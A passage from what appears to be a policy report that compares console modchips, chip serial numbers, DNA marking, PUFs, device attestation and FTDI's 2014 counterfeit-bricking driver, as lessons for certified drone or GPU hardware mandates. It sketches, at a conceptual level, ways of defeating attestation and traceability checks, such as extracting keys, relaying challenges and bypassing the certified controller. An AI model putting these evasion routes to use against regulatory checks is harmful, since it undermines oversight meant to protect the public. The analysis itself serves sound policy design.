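| Wii | November 2006 | A Milan court was hearing Nintendo's modchip case by December 2011 | Five years |
| Switch | March 2017 | Team Xecuter hacked it in 2017, according to TweakTown | Under a year, if that date is right |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | Owners were using MIG cards by September 2025 | Three months |

The date for the Switch may be too early, but even if the correct date is a year later, the console was exposed for most of its commercial life. The Switch 2 evidence covers only copied cartridges and does not show that anyone made the console run unsigned software. That distinction would matter under a GPU mandate, where the danger would come from unapproved programs and not from copies of approved ones.

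Even less is known about how many owners used these products. Console makers rarely publish a count of modified machines. Prosecutors said that Team Xecuter had cost game companies more than $65 million. At $60 a game, that is roughly 1.1 million lost sales. If each customer would otherwise have bought ten games, the group had about 110,000 customers. If each would have bought two, it had about 540,000. Nintendo has sold more than 150 million Switch consoles, so either number would be well under 1% of owners, even if all of the group's customers had a Switch.

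This calculation is only as good as the loss estimate, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* doesn't include the method behind it. The calculation also leaves out owners who used another seller's products or free software. Still, it suggests that a check can fail within a year or two of a console's release while most owners keep using the console as the maker intended. Opening a console takes some skill and may ruin it, and many people are content to pay for games.

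### New hardware and online bans

Nintendo could not fix the flaw that Team Xecuter first used in the Switch with a software update, because the flaw was in the console's main chip. It released a revised model with a newer version of the chip, but TweakTown reports that the group hacked that one too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the group kept releasing new devices as console companies announced new security features. The revision also left the flaw in consoles already sold, which owners can keep using or sell second-hand. A regulator that found a similar flaw in a certified drone controller would have to either recall the old controllers or tolerate them.

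Nintendo can also refuse service to a console. A Switch 2 identifies itself when it connects to Nintendo's servers, which makes Nintendo a relying party. In 2025 the company banned owners who had gone online with a MIG card, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch Modder Hit With $2 Million Damages Fine In Piracy Lawsuit*. They lose online play and downloads but can still use the console offline.

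The bans also seem to have caught some innocent buyers of second-hand goods. This could happen if a previous owner copied a cartridge before selling it, because the same cartridge would then appear to be in two consoles at once, and Nintendo could not tell from that alone which owner had the copy. Bans are cheap and work in every country, but a company that relies on them needs a way for wrongly banned customers to appeal.

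### What the law forbids

Copying a game without permission was already illegal. Modchip sellers raised a different question, because a person can sell a chip without copying anything.

Section 1201 of the American copyright code makes it illegal to bypass, deactivate or impair a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids trafficking in tools for doing so, and two of the three counts in Nintendo's civil suit against Bowser were based on that ban (Dorsey's *Nintendo Commences Legal Battle Against Real World Bowser* (2021)). A seller can be liable even if nobody proves that a customer pirated a game. Each trafficking offense carries up to five years in prison.

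Australia's law was narrower. It protected only measures designed "to prevent or inhibit the infringement of copyright", and Stevens's lawyers argued that the PlayStation's check did not do that. They said the infringement took place when somebody burned the disc. The check only stopped the copy from running afterwards, and playing a copied game was not itself an infringement. Sony replied that the check discouraged copying by making copies useless, and that the console made a further copy of part of the game in its working memory during play.

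Stevens won at trial, lost on appeal, and won again in the High Court of Australia in October 2005. The High Court reasoned in part that Sony's interpretation would protect more than copyright. The PlayStation also refused games sold for other regions, so an Australian could not play a game she had lawfully bought in the United States. Lawyers Weekly's *The chips are down for Sony* (2005) mentions that modchips let people play cheaper games from abroad. The judges were also reluctant to interpret a definition broadly when selling a forbidden device could mean prison.

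Fitzgerald and Suzor, in *The Australian Sony PlayStation Case*, saw the ruling as a victory for consumer liberty. But Australia had already signed a trade agreement with the United States that required stronger protection, and in 2006 Parliament extended the law to cover access controls, except region locks on games.

European Union law fell between these two. PC Box, an Italian shop, sold Nintendo consoles with modchips and *homebrew*, programs that independent developers write for a console without its maker's approval. The shop argued that Nintendo's real purpose was to stop people from using their consoles to play music and films. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law could protect a check split between the game and the console, but only if the check was proportionate. The Italian court would have to ask whether another measure could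 protect the games comparably well while interfering less with lawful uses. It could also examine how often people used the modchips for piracy and how often for lawful purposes, as IPPT's *Circumventing technological measures can be legitimate under certain circumstances* explains.

In September 2026 a court in The Hague applied this reasoning to an online shop that sold MIG cards. According to Nintendo's statement in GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo wins legal battle against Mig Switch cards in the Netherlands*, the court found that the cards' main purpose was to get around Nintendo's protection and ordered the shop to stop selling them. The shop kept no stock in Europe, and customers received their cards directly from Asia, mostly China. The order binds that shop, but the suppliers can still ship to others. Days later, Frank found twelve offers for the MIG Switch on Kleinanzeigen, a German site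 for second-hand goods.

Because these laws protect copyrighted works rather than airspace, a legislature would probably have to write a separate ban on tools that defeat a drone's proof check. The console cases suggest how sellers would challenge it. If the ban covered only tools for bypassing measures that "prevent unlawful flight", a seller could argue, as Stevens did, that the check also stops legal flights, such as those inside the owner's barn. If it followed the European test, a seller could collect evidence from farmers and hobbyists who used the bypass harmlessly. A ban for GPUs would be easier to defend on this point, because running unapproved software, an innocent use of a console, is what a GPU mandate would prohibit.

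### How far the comparison holds

Console makers can tolerate a good deal of piracy. Nintendo's net profit rose 51% in the first three quarters of its 2025 financial year, mostly because of the Switch 2, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Nintendo is suing the US government over Trump's tariffs* (2026). MIG cards were on sale throughout that period. A game company might accept 1% leakage, but 1% of the GPUs capable of training a dangerous model could be enough to train one.

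Physical access also differs from case to case. The owner of a console or drone can open it at leisure at home, where nobody will inspect it. Large groups of AI chips are usually in data centers that inspectors could visit, so an added circuit would be more likely to be discovered there, though a chip in a private office would be as easy to tamper with as a console.

Online bans work on console owners because they want to play against their friends and download new games. Owners of drones and AI chips may not need anything comparable from a regulator.

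Console owners need modchips partly because no shop sells an unrestricted Switch and other companies' consoles don't run Nintendo's games. A drone owner, by contrast, can buy an unrestricted hobby board. More drones may therefore fly without signature checks than the effort Team Xecuter's customers put into defeating them would suggest.

Nintendo pays for its own lawsuits because each modified console may cost it game sales. The maker of a drone controller would have no such reason to pursue owners who alter the device, so the public would have to pay for investigators.

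## Serial numbers, physical markings and cryptographic identity

An investigator examining a suspicious drone controller first has to identify it and work out where it came from. The maker may have printed on it a code shared by thousands of controllers, a serial number unique to that one, or a mark that is hard to copy. If the controller contains a device key, she can also use the key to verify the controller's identity.

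| Form of identity | What a match shows | How somebody can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Lot or date code | The maker produced a batch with this code | Print the code on other chips |
| Serial number | The maker gave this number to one unit | Copy the number from a genuine unit |
| Mark that is hard to copy | Somebody with the right material marked this unit | Imitate the material, or get a bad chip marked |
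| Device key | A chip that holds this secret is answering now | Extract the key, or put the genuine chip beside an uncontrolled one |

### Batch codes and serial numbers

Most chips carry a part number, a date code and often a *lot code*, which identifies the batch they came from. The maker uses these codes to trace a manufacturing fault and recall the right batch. They also expose careless forgers, like the vendors who sold memory chips to GAO with dates years after the last shipment, but a forger can avoid such mistakes by copying a code from a real batch.

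Numbering every unit helps only if outsiders cannot guess the numbers. If a maker numbers units in sequence, a forger who has seen 1000412 can print 1000413 and expect it to be valid. If the maker instead issues a million codes at random from a trillion possible ones, an invented code has a one in a million chance of being real, and the forger has to copy codes from genuine products.

SEMI, a chip industry association, first published T20, a standard based on this principle, in 2008. An authentication body issues an unpredictable code that anyone in the distribution chain can check. T20 was meant for buyers who cannot get a part from authorized dealers. It does not record where the product has been. According to Circuits Assembly's *New SEMI Standards Counter Fake Chips*, checks are free for the buyer, and the codes cannot prevent copying or theft but can reveal them.

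Debra Vogler, a trade journalist who covered the original proposal, described encrypted codes on the packaging or carriers that hold chips in transit. If the code is on the reel instead of on each chip, a dealer could buy a genuine reel, sell its chips, refill it with refurbished ones and resell it with a code that passes every check. Vogler also reported that the industry had not yet decided who would run the system and its database.

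A later standard, T23, tracks individual chips to find the cause of failures. SEMI (2019) designed it to give each chip one identity that stays with it through manufacture, testing and assembly into the finished machine, stored in the chip's memory or as a square barcode on the package. SEMI's *Dave Huntley*, an article by the chairman of the group that wrote T23, describes a company that finds a fault in a module containing several chips. The company sends the module's number to the firm that assembled it, receives the numbers of the chips inside, and asks the factories that made those chips for their records.

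The T23 number contains no information about the chip because manufacturers worry about hackers and competitors. The records are available only through business relationships and confidentiality agreements. A car maker has those with its suppliers, but someone who buys an obsolete chip from an independent distributor usually doesn't. The buyers with the most reason to doubt a chip's history therefore usually can't use the number to check it.

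SEMI also began work on an anti-counterfeiting standard for recording each change of custody. According to Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain*, SEMI decided to build agreement among companies and other standards bodies before going further.

### When one serial number turns up twice

Suppose an importer copies the serial number of a certified drone controller onto look-alike boards. The aviation authority keeps a register of the numbers that inspectors and docking stations record, and flags any number recorded on two devices in the same month. Each device has a 5% chance of being recorded in a given month, independently of the others.

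If *n* devices share the number and each is seen with probability *p*, the register misses the copying when it sees none of them or exactly one. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of seeing exactly one is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance of catching the copies is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With 100 devices, the chance of seeing none is 0.6% and the chance of seeing exactly one is 3.1%, so the register detects the copying about 96% of the time. With two devices, both must be seen, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

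| Devices with the same number | Chance that the register flags it in a month |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 96% |

An importer trying to avoid detection will copy many serial numbers once each. If 100 look-alikes each copy a different genuine number, there are 100 pairs of devices with matching numbers, and the chance that the register flags even one pair in a month is only 22%. If it flags one, the importer can keep using the other 99 numbers. A single pair has a 3% chance of discovery over a year and 26% over ten years, if sightings in different months are independent.

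The register also has to distinguish two devices with the same number from one device seen twice. That is easy if the number appears in two distant cities within an hour, but hard if the sightings are a week apart. And the importer can copy numbers from genuine controllers that will never be seen, such as those in crashed drones. The device with the copied number is then the only one using it, so the register has nothing to flag unless somebody reported the crash.

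Seeing devices more often helps much more than waiting longer. If every drone had a 50% chance of being seen each month, the register would catch 25% of pairs. At 95%, it would catch 90%. A docking station that every drone visits daily could achieve the higher rate, but a few inspectors at airfields could not.

A flag also doesn't show which controller is the copy. If the authority blocks the number, it grounds the honest owner too. Nintendo seems to have penalized some buyers of second-hand games in a similar way. If the authority leaves the number active, both controllers keep flying while somebody investigates.

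### Plant DNA on military chips

Anyone who can read a serial number can copy it. The Pentagon's Defense Logistics Agency wanted a mark that forgers could not reproduce even if they could see it. It chose an ink containing plant-derived DNA, made by Applied DNA Sciences of Stony Brook, New York. The ink contains a code unique to whoever applied it. An inspector finds the mark with a handheld scanner and can then swab it for a laboratory to identify.

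The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) tested the ink for more than 18 months before requiring it. Its *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) describes trials on about 14,000 chips at an American factory and more than 350,000 at a large plant overseas. An outside laboratory tried and failed to defeat the mark by chemical and mechanical means, and the DLA could authenticate every swab that came back from a trial run. These results are good evidence that the ink is durable and some evidence that it is hard to forge.

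The Defense Logistics Agency's *DNA Authentication Marking on Items in FSC 5962* (2012) announced in August 2012 that the requirement would apply from November to microcircuits, which the agency considered at high risk. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2012), representing chip makers, objected strongly. It predicted a "false sense of security" and costs of many millions of dollars that its members would probably not recover from sales, and it disliked making a whole industry's security depend on one company. According to the Mil-Aero Blog (2012), the association thought a counterfeiter "need only mimic the material of the marker". That may be enough to fool the handheld scanner, but the laboratory test is harder to pass. Officials at JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, also wondered whether the ink met military rules on permanence, storage temperature and resistance to fungus.

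Suppliers also resisted DNA marking. In a straw poll reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The microelectronics DNA marking moral dilemma*, 19 companies were not pursuing it, and 13 of those said they never would. The DLA began paying for one annual license per supplier, which covered the unique mark, ink, detectors, testing and training, according to the magazine's *Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) to reimburse semiconductor makers* (2013).

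In December 2014 the DLA stopped having suppliers apply the DNA mark and moved the work to its own laboratory in Columbus, Ohio. It expected to mark about 85,000 chips a year and to save money and delivery time (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, 2014). Suppliers instead had to document each chip's path back to its manufacturer, according to Circuits Assembly's *US DLA to Centralize DNA Marking of Components*. Those without the documents could still sell chips if the DLA had approved them to test parts. By September 2016 the laboratory had marked more than 120,000 chips, and more than 700,000 marked chips were in circulation, according to Jones's *DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention* (2016).

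These totals count marked chips, not counterfeits caught. The 2014 change also altered what the mark means. A mark that the original manufacturer applies at the factory is evidence that the chip is genuine, while one that the DLA applies after delivery shows that the DLA bought the chip, and from whom. If a good fake passed the inspection on arrival, the laboratory would give it an authentic mark. The mark would still help investigators identify the supplier, which is often impossible otherwise once a chip has left its packaging. That would have been useful in the bins where DLA staff had mixed identical parts from different suppliers.

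The original rule also covered only loose microcircuits sold directly to the DLA, and excluded chips already soldered to boards. It would not have applied to any of the Senate's three aircraft cases, because contractors had bought the parts themselves.

The DLA kept buying the ink for years. A 2021 notice in SAM Daily, a website that republishes federal contract notices, proposed another contract of up to five years for marks, ink, tests and training. But commercial customers never bought enough, and Applied DNA Sciences closed its tagging business in early 2025 after nearly two decades, cutting about a fifth of its staff. One obstacle was that the marks needed dedicated readers, while rival products worked with an ordinary smartphone, according to SecuringIndustry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business*. In November 2025 the company renamed itself BNB Plus and made holding cryptocurrency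 its main business, according to its announcement, *Applied DNA Rebrands as BNB Plus Corp*.

In April 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency's *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* asked companies to suggest new or alternative ways to trace individual chips to the vendor that sold them. The chip makers had been right about the risk of depending on one supplier. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Anti-Counterfeiting* still lists preventing mandates for specific marking techniques among its aims. A certified-hardware mandate that prescribed one company's secure chip would probably meet the same opposition and have the same problem if that company left the business.

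### A tiny chip and a natural fingerprint

In 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced SHIELD, a program to give ordinary chips a cryptographic identity. It aimed to make a separate chip, or *dielet*, about a tenth of a millimetre on each side and costing less than a cent. A manufacturer would put the dielet in an ordinary chip's package without connecting the two electrically. An inspector's probe would power the dielet by radio, and a central server would send it a challenge. The dielet would reply with an encrypted answer and a reading from passive sensors, which might show that light had entered the package.

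Chenglu Jin and Marten van Dijk, then at the University of Connecticut, found a flaw in DARPA's published example protocol. A thief could tamper with packages, check which chips' sensors had detected the tampering, and sell only the others. They proposed a repair that needed little extra circuitry. The price of under a cent was a target. In 2026 the DLA, the military's main buyer of spare parts, was still looking for a way to trace single chips, so SHIELD had evidently not become the standard solution even there.

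SHIELD identifies only the dielet, which has no connection to the circuit beside it. A valid response therefore shows that the package is probably intact, but the buyer has to trust the manufacturer about what the package contains. A refurbished chip in its original package could pass the check.

A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, avoids the extra chip by using random differences in the silicon. The most common type uses SRAM, a kind of memory found in most processors. Each SRAM cell has two opposing halves, and when the power comes on it settles at 0 or 1 depending on which half is slightly stronger. The factory cannot control this, so each chip starts up with its own pattern.

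The pattern varies slightly between readings. If a chip uses 256 cells, heat or noise might change 15 of them from one reading to the next, while two different chips would differ in about 128. A checker could accept any reading with fewer than 64 differences and almost never confuse two chips. A device key must be exactly the same every time, so to derive one from the pattern, the chip also stores error-correcting data that reveals nothing useful about the key. The key exists only while the chip has power, so a thief who opens an unpowered chip will not find it in memory.

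Despite their name, physically unclonable functions can sometimes be cloned. In 2013 a team in Berlin led by Clemens Helfmeier read the start-up pattern of one chip and used an ion beam to alter another chip's circuits until it produced the same pattern. This required expensive laboratory equipment, so it is a greater threat to chips that protect something valuable than to chips in ordinary consumer goods. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) summarizes a talk in which Bertrand Cambou, of High Entropy Security, acknowledged that attackers can sometimes replicate or approximate SRAM patterns. He proposed measuring a chip repeatedly and using AI to distinguish its natural noise from an imitation. His company works in this field, and the summary includes no test results.

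PUFs have done better commercially than plant DNA. Several chip makers sell products that derive keys from SRAM patterns, and in 2024 Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, bought Intrinsic ID, a Dutch PUF specialist. A PUF creates and stores a secret, but the buyer still needs a reliable record of which secret belongs to which chip.

### Attestation, step by step

With a device key, a docking station can check a drone controller without trusting its label.

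1. **The chip makes its own key.** On the production line, the controller's secure chip generates a random private key, which never leaves the chip. It calculates the matching public key and sends that out. Nobody at the factory sees the private key, so nobody there can copy or lose it.
2. **The maker issues a certificate.** The maker signs a short record that contains the public key, the serial number and the model. The aviation authority has in turn signed the maker's own public key, so anybody who trusts the authority can check the whole chain.
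3. **The docking station sends a fresh challenge.** This is a long random number that the station has never used before.
4. **The chip signs an answer.** As the controller started up, the secure chip calculated a *hash* of its software, a short number that changes if anybody alters the software. It now signs the hash together with the challenge.
5. **The station checks everything.** It verifies the maker's certificate, uses the public key inside to verify the answer, and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent and that the software is an approved version. Then it looks up the controller in a *revocation list* of keys that the authority no longer accepts.

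A look-alike board with a copied serial number fails at step 4, because it has no private key that matches the certificate. This check catches the board the first time it tries to dock, a large improvement on the register, which catches a single copied number only when both devices happen to appear in it.

Operators are tempted to simplify steps 3 and 5. A station that reuses its challenges will accept recorded answers. A station that last updated its revocation list a month ago will accept any key that the authority has cancelled since.

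### What a valid answer leaves open

**An attacker may have extracted the key.** In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a probe for less than $1,000, placed it between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the key that the machine used for attestation. The processor was using Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which Tegmark and Omohundro had listed as an existing step towards secure hardware. Intel responded that its design does not cover attackers with physical access to the memory. That limit is reasonable for a company renting a computer in someone else's guarded data center, but under a mandate the owner has physical access and may be trying to escape the rule.

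A board with an extracted key is like one with a copied serial number, except that it passes every check in step 5. An importer who puts one extracted key in 100 boards will probably appear in the register within a month, but one who extracts a key from a single drone and uses it in one look-alike probably will not. Each extraction costs money, while reading a printed number is free, so giving 100 look-alikes 100 different keys is much harder than giving them 100 different serial numbers.

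Privacy protections can make the problem worse. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for login devices, has makers put the same attestation key in at least 100,000 devices so that websites cannot use the key to track an individual. If a thief extracts a shared key, the authority has to choose between accepting the thief's copies and rejecting at least 100,000 genuine devices.

A correct signature doesn't prove that the genuine chip is in control. A drone owner can leave the certified controller in place, with power and an antenna, and connect the motors to a hobby board. The docking station then receives a correct signature from an approved controller running approved software, while the hobby board flies the drone. The certified controller doesn't even need to be in the drone, because a radio link could pass the challenge to it at the owner's home and return its answer. Limits on the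 reply time can expose a distant chip, and some proposals for AI chips use the same idea to check their location.

One defence is to make the motors' speed controllers accept only signed commands from the secure chip. The speed controllers then also need keys, and the owner can replace those controllers too. This helps the regulator somewhat, since replacing five parts is more work than replacing one, but the owner can still get around the check as long as each part is a standard item sold separately. A GPU is harder to bypass this way if the proof check and the arithmetic are on the same piece of silicon, because there is no wire between them to reroute.

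**The maker may certify devices it shouldn't.** A factory with an order for 50,000 controllers could produce 60,000 and sign certificates for all of them, or for an export version whose check is switched off. Every signature would be valid. As with the Dongguan laboratory and the Korean cable tests, a relying party can verify only that an approved company signed. The authority could require makers to publish each certificate in a public log and compare the total with the number of secure chips they bought. If it found fraud, it could revoke the maker's key, but that would also invalidate the controllers of honest customers, much as American truck companies had to replace logging devices that the government removed from its list.

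A device's identity may never be checked. Attestation begins when a relying party sends a challenge, and a drone that takes off from a field never receives one. Earlier forms of identity had the same weakness. Anybody can check a T20 code, but a buyer who is happy with a cheap chip has no reason to, and a mechanic without a scanner can't read a DNA mark.

### Unit-level traceability in 2025 and 2026

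Few of the chips in use can produce an attestation, so most buyers still rely on printed numbers and paperwork. Traceability varies from factory to factory. A supplier of car electronics promised customers that they could trace a module back to the first tests on its silicon "within seconds", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Need for Traceability in Auto Chips*. But Custodio, dela Fuente and Abug (2025) report in *DTT* that at Ampleon's factory in the Philippines, operators still had to enter each unit without a barcode by hand for every test. This was workable for small orders but impractical for large ones.

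The most ambitious recent American work comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance. NIST found that existing systems for tracing products were often fragmented and confined to one industry. Its *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* notes that operators of critical infrastructure have limited ability to get trustworthy histories of the components they depend on.

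NIST published a second draft of its approach to supply-chain traceability in July 2025 and the final version in September 2026. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, describes a common format for supply-chain records that companies can link cryptographically without handing them to a central database. Earlier NIST slides list five types of record: make, assemble, transport, receive and employ. An employ record shows where somebody installed the part.

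For a drone controller, the chip maker would write the first record. The board factory would add an "assemble" record containing a hash of the chip maker's record, the shipper would add one containing a hash of the factory's record, and so on until the owner installed the board. An inspector would start from the last record and read backwards. If a broker had changed the date in an earlier record, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next record, and she would know that someone had altered the history. Companies could choose which details to disclose, so a factory could prove that it made a part without revealing its processes.

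This would have made the Senate's investigation much easier. But the links only show that nobody changed a record after writing it. If a refurbisher records an old chip as new, the false record will still pass the hash check. The records also need a way to identify the physical part. If that is a printed serial number, someone can copy it onto a second chip, and both chips will appear to have the same history. An inspector would notice if two customers recorded receiving the same serial number, but the second customer might not record it.

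The framework is voluntary guidance, so brokers do not have to join. NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* announced the final version while the sample software that companies could build on was still under review. The framework will probably first help manufacturers who already cooperate and want to exchange records more cheaply. Under a mandate, an authority could require an unbroken chain of records for each certified controller before registering the drone.

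## Disabling look-alikes remotely: the FTDI driver of 2014

In 2014 FTDI, a chip company based in Glasgow, used an ordinary software update to disable imitations of its best-known product that people had bought and were using.

### The FT232 and its imitations

The FT232 chip lets a computer exchange data over USB with equipment that has a *serial port* but no USB circuit. A serial port is an older, simpler connection that sends data one bit at a time. Manufacturers put the chip in cables, test instruments and hobby boards such as the Arduino. The computer also needs a *driver*, a program the operating system uses to control hardware. FTDI writes the driver for its chips, and Microsoft distributes it through Windows Update, which installs updates automatically.

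Every USB device sends the computer two numbers when plugged in, and Windows uses the pair to choose a driver, as Techdirt's *IP Is No Excuse* explains. The USB industry group gives each company a vendor number, and the company gives each type of chip a product number. Neither number is secret, so an imitator can copy FTDI's pair and sell a chip that works with FTDI's driver, without writing a driver or paying to have one certified.

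FTDI first noticed the problem when it received samples of a slow, unstable Chinese-made cable. In Adafruit's *Exclusive interview with Fred Dart CEO of FTDI* (2016), Dart recalled that the date code on the chip did not match the company's records. The underside was marked "Made in China", although FTDI neither makes nor assembles chips there. The company had the package opened and found what looked like a general-purpose microcontroller programmed to behave like an FT232.

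Dart attributed 90% of the problem to cheap copies of Arduino boards from anonymous online sellers. He guessed that counterfeits had cost FTDI hundreds of thousands of dollars, a modest sum for a company that sold tens of millions of chips a year. He worried more about the company's reputation, because people who bought a bad imitation blamed FTDI and called its support staff.

### A product number set to zero

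On August 26, 2014, FTDI released two new versions of its Windows driver, which Windows Update later began to install. If the owner of an imitation FT232 plugged it in, the driver changed its product number from 6001 to 0000, according to SparkFun's *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips*. The new number was stored in the chip's permanent memory, and Windows, Mac and Linux computers all failed to recognize it, so moving the device to another computer did not help.

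*usb* (Hilliard, 2020), a proposal to repair the chips from within Linux, describes the difference that FTDI exploited. A genuine FT232 stores a value sent to an even-numbered memory address only after another value arrives for an odd-numbered one, while the imitations store the first value immediately. FTDI's driver sent values only to even addresses, so it changed the imitations' memory but not that of genuine chips. The driver also changed a second value so that the *checksum*, a number calculated from the memory's contents to detect errors, still matched.

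Owners began reporting dead devices in early October, and members of EEVblog, an electronics forum, worked out the cause. The story spread widely after Hackaday covered it on October 22. FTDI at first pointed to its license agreement and said it was "definitely not targeting end users", according to MetaFilter's *FTDI driver destroys devices* (2014). Consumerist's *Windows Update Breaking Counterfeit Computer Chips* (2014) reports that the license warned that using the software with a non-genuine component "MAY IRRETRIEVABLY DAMAGE THAT COMPONENT". But Windows Update could install the driver silently, so many owners would never have seen the warning.

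That same Wednesday, FTDI removed both versions from Windows Update, according to Microsoft's statement in The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on*. On Friday, Dart promised a new driver that would still reject imitations but not affect the owner's hardware. The following week another FTDI manager, Gordon Lunn, apologized to people who had thought their parts were genuine. He said the company might help some of them if they helped it trace the source of the parts, according to Flaherty's *Fake Chip Furor Challenges Counterfeiters* (2014).

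FTDI also denied that the driver contained a "fake detection" algorithm. This was true only in the narrow sense that the driver didn't need to identify imitations, because it could send the same values to every chip and only the imitations would change. Hector Martin, a programmer known as marcan, took the driver's code apart, and Hackaday called the result clear evidence that FTDI was disabling the chips intentionally. Dart more or less confirmed this in 2016, when he told Adafruit that FTDI's first response had been to detect counterfeit chips and stop them from using its drivers.

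### Repairing the chips

Withdrawing the driver did not restore the chips it had already changed. Their owners could restore the old number with FTDI's own configuration tool, on a computer that did not have the new driver. If they then plugged the device into a Windows computer that still had it, the driver would set the number back to zero. Owners therefore also had to return their computers to an older version of the driver, and those who didn't know what had happened were likely to conclude that the device had broken.

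Linux developers had a workaround within weeks. Kroah-Hartman (2014), in *usb*, circulated a change by Perry Hung that made Linux accept FTDI chips with a product number of zero, so people could use the devices on Linux without altering the chips.

Six years later, James Hilliard was still finding zeroed chips in unrelated projects. He proposed that Linux restore the number automatically, arguing that people were throwing away working equipment because they weren't told it could be repaired. Linux could recognize chips that FTDI's driver had zeroed by checking the second value the driver altered, which would be zero if an owner had deliberately chosen the number 0000. The other developers objected, and Kroah-Hartman wrote that reprogramming people's chips when they least expected it was "much the same thing that the Windows drivers are doing". His objection is a good one even though Hilliard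 wanted to help, since an owner who didn't ask for a repair can't judge whether it is safe.

### The message of 2016

In early 2016, users found that a new FTDI driver put the text "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" into the data when it detected an imitation, instead of changing the chip's memory as the earlier driver had. Dart told Adafruit that the vast majority of customers who made suggestions after the first driver had favored this approach. He also said the message saved FTDI's support staff time because it made the cause obvious.

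The driver sent its message down the serial line to the attached equipment, which might be a motor controller, so the cause was not obvious to owners who could not see the message. Hackaday warned that the text could make some equipment behave oddly. In the comments under Hackaday's *Adafruit Interviews The CEO Of FTDI* (2016), some readers thought that Windows drivers could not easily open a warning window. Another pointed out that a driver can report a fault in Device Manager, the Windows list of hardware, which marks the device with an exclamation point.

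### Property, consent and trust

FTDI had a strong case for refusing to support copies. It had paid to develop, test and certify the driver, which the imitators used for free. A company has no general duty to keep its software working with a competitor's product, let alone one that carries a forgery of the company's logo. Lunn also argued that attackers might load malicious software onto imitations built from microcontrollers, whereas nobody could change what a genuine chip does.

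All of this justifies a driver that will not work with imitations, but not one that changes a chip belonging to somebody else. Public Knowledge, an American digital rights group that Techdirt quotes, argued that FTDI's rights in its brand did not entitle it to break its customers' property, and that it should have gone to court. Dart answered that courts were of little use. He had hired a law firm in China, but he believed he was dealing with a professional gang, and sellers who received legal letters vanished and came back under new names.

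The same difficulty undermines the argument that disabling look-alikes deters counterfeiters. Some Hackaday readers expected angry owners to complain to sellers, who would then choose their suppliers more carefully. That may have worked with established shops, but if 90% of the imitations came from anonymous sellers who could change their names, most owners had nobody to complain to, and the sellers had already been paid.

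Most owners also had no practical way to avoid the problem. Consumerist compared checking for counterfeit chips to inspecting every hose in a washing machine before buying the machine. Even SparkFun, an electronics retailer with about 30 products that used the chip, could immediately rule out counterfeits only in the products it had assembled itself, using chips from reputable distributors. It had to test the boards that arrived ready-made.

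Whether FTDI broke the law is less certain. Public Knowledge thought deliberately disabling the chips would be illegal, and some Techdirt readers cited the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer. A court would have had to decide whether the act covers a serial chip and whether the license gave FTDI permission. FTDI's position on permission looks weak, because warning owners that software may cause damage does not ask them to consent to deliberate damage, and many owners never saw the warning.

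Legislators could authorize a regulator enforcing a certified-hardware mandate to disable devices, which would put it in a different legal position from FTDI. Similarly, police may take forged banknotes from someone who accepted them in good faith, but the bank that issued the originals may not. The regulator would still need to give owners notice and a way to appeal, and FTDI offered neither before it changed their chips.

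FTDI also lost some buyers of its genuine chips. On brainwagon, the hardware company Evil Mad Scientist said it bought only from reputable sources but doubted its customers would assume so, and concluded it was best not to use FTDI parts. Some device owners considered turning off automatic updates, which also deliver security fixes. If a regulator used updates to disable look-alikes, owners of certified devices might refuse updates too, fearing that a mistake would disable theirs.

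### How many genuine devices a test would disable

Suppose 10 million devices are in use and 1% of them, or 100,000, are fake. A test catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the genuine devices.

- It disables 99% of the 100,000 fakes, which is 99,000 devices.
- It also disables 0.1% of the 9.9 million genuine devices, which is 9,900.
- The total is 108,900, of which 9,900, or about 9%, are genuine.

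The test wrongly flags only one genuine device in a thousand, yet about one in 11 of the owners it affects has a genuine device. The share of affected owners with genuine devices depends heavily on how common fakes are.

| Share of devices that are fake | Fakes disabled | Genuine devices disabled | Genuine share of those disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990,000 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
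| 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 990 | 9,999 | 91% |

As a mandate becomes more effective and look-alikes become rarer, a larger share of the devices it disables will be certified ones. A regulator could reduce these mistakes by disabling only devices that also fail a second, independent test. With the same error rates and 1% fakes, two tests would disable about 98,000 fakes and only about 10 genuine devices. But the tests would have to make errors for different reasons, and a certified controller with damaged memory would probably fail both.

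Repeated testing makes the problem worse. If a driver tests each device once a week and errors occur at random, a genuine device has about a 5% chance of at least one false rejection within a year. A driver that only refuses to work would accept the device at the next test, but if the driver rewrites the device's memory, one false rejection is enough to disable it.

These rates are invented, and FTDI published none for its own test. The test was probably safe for genuine chips, because it relied on a fixed feature of their design rather than a varying measurement. It was much less reliable at separating counterfeits from lawful copies. A chip that behaves like an FT232 may be a legal substitute if it doesn't carry FTDI's logo, and software cannot read what is printed on the package, as a commenter noted under Hackaday's *Unbricking a counterfeit FTDI chip* (2015). Dart regarded copying the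 vendor number as theft in itself, but some Hackaday readers thought that only members of the USB group had promised not to.

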